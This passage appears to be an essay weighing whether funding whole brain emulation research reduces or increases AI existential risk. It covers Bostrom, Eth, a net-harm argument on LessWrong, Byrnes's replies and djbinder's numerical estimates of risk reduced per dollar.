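In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom doubted that getting emulation first would make the world safer overall. His main argument, as Eth summarises it, is that the world would then probably go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. De novo AI can eventually become more powerful than any emulation, because it doesn't have to follow the design of a human brain. Someone would therefore probably build it later even if emulations came first. If de novo AI came first and went well, it could manage the arrival of emulations.

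Eth replies that ems might make the later transition much safer. Suppose de novo AI carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if biological people build it, and the arrival of ems carries a 2 per cent risk. Getting emulation first is then safer only if ems can cut the risk from de novo AI to below about 8 per cent. That seems possible if ems are wise, numerous and in no hurry, but less likely in the competitive economy that Hanson describes.

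Bostrom also thought that emulation would progress less abruptly than AI, giving people more time to respond. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, questions this because there is an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation. The notes don't give the reason, but one would be Hanson's point that a partial emulation can't do anyone's job, so employers might go from having no use for emulations to wanting millions of them within a year.

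Bostrom thought neuromorphic AI was the most dangerous of the three routes because it would be too messy to align easily and, unlike a copy of a whole person, might lack compassion. Work on emulation could lead to neuromorphic AI by accident, so he suggested that promoting de novo AI might be better even if emulation would be the safest route.

If, in the same example, ems cut the later risk from de novo AI to 5 per cent, the total risk with emulation first is 6.9 per cent, which is 3.1 percentage points better than with de novo AI first. If neuromorphic AI carries a 20 per cent risk, reaching it by accident is 10 points worse than going straight to de novo AI. A programme is then worth starting only if it is more than three times as likely to lead to emulation as to neuromorphic AI, and few neuroscientists could promise those odds with today's knowledge of the brain.

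Eth accepts the danger and would speed up emulation only in ways that don't make neuromorphic AI more likely to come first. He proposes nanoscale neural probes, devices small enough to record what happens inside and between the cells of a living brain. Emulation depends on this detail more than neuromorphic AI does, so the probes should help emulation more. They would also help neuromorphic AI overtake de novo AI. But Eth expects neuromorphic AI and emulation to arrive close together, so a few years' difference is more likely to change which of them comes first than whether neuromorphic AI arrives before de novo AI.

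This argument was more persuasive in 2017. If de novo AI arrives in the 2030s and emulation decades later, a few years' difference between the brain-based routes won't change which technology comes first. Recordings from inside living neurons could also help neuromorphic designers more than Eth assumed, because they would show how brains learn.

### The argument that partial success does harm

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful*, which appeared on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further than Bostrom did. Its author thinks that a true emulation would be very valuable, and might even save humanity from dangerous AI. The objection is to the research that would have to come before it:

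1. To emulate a person, researchers have to solve many separate problems, from tracing the wiring to modelling the slow chemistry of learning. Some of these are much harder than others.
2. They will therefore be able to emulate parts of a brain, or some aspects of how it works, long before they can emulate all of it.
3. A true emulation would be powerful because of how brains compute, so partial emulations that get close to one will reveal some of those methods.
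4. AI developers are better than emulation researchers at turning such methods into working systems, and will use them.
5. A programme that gets part of the way therefore speeds up dangerous AI without producing an emulated person who could help.

The author thinks most programmes would stop between 5% and 95% of the way to whole brain emulation, a range in which they do harm. An accurate long-term model of one neuron would count as a partial emulation, because it would show how a neuron learns. A partial emulation doesn't have to look like a person or speak.

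Hanson hoped that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it, but the post's author doubts that this would work in practice. To save time and computing, researchers would have to simplify the neurons, test small pieces and use machine learning to fill the gaps in their data. A commenter, evidently the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, makes a similar point about Pong, a video game from 1972. He writes that even the fastest modern computer can't run it at normal speed by simulating every transistor in a chip.

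Machine learning also weakens the case that emulations would be safe. Finding some method that makes a simulated brain perform well is easier than finding the one the human brain uses, so researchers might end up with a mind that acts like a person for 30 seconds and then gradually becomes something else. They could avoid studying how neurons learn by leaving every synapse at a fixed strength, but the result would be about as useful as the language models companies already sell.

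A commenter on *Digital people could make AI safer* suggested keeping the research secret. That might work for a small project, but an emulation programme would need thousands of people and microscopes for many years. Staff would leave, and rivals would learn that the approach worked even if they didn't learn how. The critic of emulation research notes that Flourish, a company with a reported $500 million, already wants brain data to help discover the brain's "core algorithm". Such a company would have strong reasons to hire away an emulation programme's staff.

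Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute, since researchers have already simulated parts of a fly's brain without emulating the fly. Step 3 is much less certain. A model of a neuron might reveal a better way to learn, or how living cells get around problems that computer chips don't have. Step 4 also requires the method to be better than what AI developers already use, which is harder now than in 2016.

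### Funding scans but not neuron models

Some people who accept part of this argument would fund better brain scanning but not better models of neurons. The brain's wiring presumably evolved to suit living neurons, so a wiring map alone may be little use for designing networks of much simpler artificial neurons. One objection is that AI developers might train their systems to imitate patterns in the brain data without knowing what the patterns mean.

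Byrnes's comments on the net-harm post contain the most detailed case for this kind of work. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses one fairly uniform learning method, and that it would be dangerous for AI developers to discover it. But small studies have already measured most of what a connectome would show about any one patch of cortex. A whole-brain connectome would add much more about the parts that produce innate drives such as loneliness and compassion. These parts contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and at the current rate of about ten a year, biologists would need centuries to work them all out. A connectome would help them choose which groups to study first. Knowing what makes people kind might help designers give an AI system good aims, and they don't need that knowledge to make it intelligent.

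The post's author aims the argument mostly at projects trying to complete an emulation, and isn't sure whether a connectome alone would speed up AI. But the author doubts that research can solve alignment without addressing how intelligence works. Funders have also been bad at predicting which safety research would help AI developers. Byrnes answers that funders should be sceptical of such claims but not reject them all. He suspects that the real disagreement is about strategy. The author mainly wants to delay AGI, so even a small acceleration matters a lot. Byrnes thinks AGI will come eventually, so he would accept a small acceleration in return for learning how to make it safe.

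Neither side is defending a programme to build brain emulations. Funding only scanning would yield knowledge about the brain, and perhaps about alignment, but a scan can't run without a model of what its neurons do. If the neuron models are the dangerous part, a cautious funder has to give up emulation itself, not just start with the safest technology.

### What $100 million would buy

djbinder also estimates how much a funder could reduce existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, by spending $100 million on emulation before AGI arrives. The estimate assumes that AGI comes first and that governments then agree to stop developing AI further. People could use the AI they already had to build emulations during this moratorium. Without one, djbinder sees no role for ems, because newer AI would soon outclass them.

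| Factor | djbinder's estimate |
|---|---|
| Time saved in building emulations after AGI | 0.3 months |
| Chance that ems are ready before the moratorium collapses only because of that saving | 0.3% |
| Chance that ems would be useful for safety in principle | 10% |
| Chance of a moratorium, if they would be | 10% |
| Reduction in existential risk if ems arrive in time | 10 percentage points |

Multiplying the last four numbers gives a risk reduction of 0.0003 percentage points, or three in a million. djbinder expresses this in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. The $100 million investment removes 0.03 basis points of risk, or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars.

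The time saved is small because AGI would redo most of the earlier work. If AGI is ten years away, the field might spend about $600 million before then, which might shorten the later work by two months. Another $100 million would be about 15 per cent of the total, so its share of the saving would be 0.3 months, or nine days. The estimate is a quarter of a month if AGI is only three years away, and a tenth of a month if it is 20 years away.

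To see whether nine days matter, djbinder supposes that the moratorium has the same chance *h* of collapsing in any month. If ems take *T* months to build and the money saves Δ months, the chance that the saving makes the difference is about

*h*Δ*e*^(−*hT*)

The extra money makes no difference if the moratorium collapses quickly, because ems won't be ready, or if it lasts for decades, because ems will arrive in time anyway. The nine days matter most when the moratorium lasts about as long as it takes to build ems. In that case, with *T* at 12 months, the chance that they make a difference is 0.9 per cent. djbinder uses 0.3 per cent because the real moratorium probably wouldn't last exactly that long.

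The chance of a moratorium is the easiest factor to dispute. This table shows how the result changes, in basis points per billion dollars, if everything else stays the same:

| Chance of a moratorium | It lasts 1 year on average | djbinder's 0.3% | It lasts 30 years on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 9.2 | 3.0 | 0.8 |

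Someone who is sure that governments will agree to a moratorium therefore gets a result only ten times as high as djbinder's. A long moratorium gives ems more time to be useful, but it makes the investment look worse because the extra money is less likely to determine whether they arrive.

djbinder thinks that $10 million might be worth spending, with a return of 1.5 basis points per billion. For $100 million to do as well, the chance of a moratorium would have to be 50 per cent. A billion dollars returns only 0.05 per billion, because spending ten times as much as $100 million saves less than twice as much time. These figures imply that returns diminish somewhat more slowly than a logarithm, with an η of about 0.7 or 0.8. They also assume that the first $10 million is the most productive. That could be true of a grant that helps existing laboratories, but probably not of a new programme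 with large fixed costs.

The estimate leaves out a halt that begins before AGI, which emulation would probably need in order to come first. Without AGI to help, emulation might take another 30 years, and extra money could save more than nine days. If $100 million brought emulation forward by a year and the halt lasted 30 years on average, the money would have about a 1.2 per cent chance of determining whether emulation came first, four times djbinder's figure. If such a halt were as likely as djbinder's moratorium, the return would be 1.2 basis points per billion. But governments would have to give up AGI for decades before they had seen it, so a probability of 2 per cent seems more reasonable than 10. That lowers the return to about 0.25 basis points per billion, close to djbinder's starting figure.

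### Whether one day matters

The memo also estimates how much the same $100 million would speed up AI. It multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress by the investment's share of the relevant neuroscience. djbinder's central estimates are 3 per cent and 7 per cent, which give 0.21 per cent of a year, or about 0.8 days. The low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days.

The 3 per cent is based mainly on the history of AI. Neuroscience clearly influenced the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks that recognise images, but djbinder credits it with at most 20 per cent of the major advances over AI's whole history, about 5 per cent over the past 15 years and almost none over the past five. The 7 per cent is based on an estimate that the world spends $1 billion to $2 billion a year on neuroscience relevant to computing, but the same appendix elsewhere gives $2 billion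 to $4 billion, which would cut the acceleration by about half.

djbinder calls one day "essentially negligible", but the benefit of the investment is tiny too. If AI arrives 0.8 days sooner, people have 0.8 days less to prepare for it. That cancels a benefit of 0.03 basis points if a whole extra year of preparation would reduce existential risk by about 14 basis points, or 0.14 percentage points. Many people who worry about AI would expect a year to help more than that. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, and thinks an extra year would remove a fiftieth of it, should conclude from djbinder's own figures that the investment does more harm than good.

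djbinder assumes that each dollar spent on emulation helps AI about as much as an average dollar spent on relevant neuroscience. The net-harm argument implies a much larger acceleration, because emulation researchers would deliberately look for the rules by which brains learn, which few other laboratories are trying to find. If a $100 million programme had even a 1 per cent chance of finding something that brought AGI forward by five years, the expected acceleration would be 18 days. The benefit would then be far too small to make up for the lost preparation time, unless that time has almost no value.

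djbinder does consider a breakthrough of that kind, and thinks it generous to give neuroscience as a whole a 20 per cent chance of one in a decade. The critic of emulation research agrees that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, but doesn't find this reassuring, because neuroscientists haven't yet learned much about how the brain computes. On that view, the past five years tell us little about what would happen if an emulation programme began to succeed.

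They agree more about a programme that fails. djbinder thinks that research on how synapses learn is the most valuable work to fund before AGI, but also the least likely to produce results in time. Results would probably benefit both emulation and AI, and without them the work won't help either much. A model of how a worm or a fly learns would therefore be a useful early test, because AI developers could try the same learning rules in their own systems and see whether those systems learned faster.
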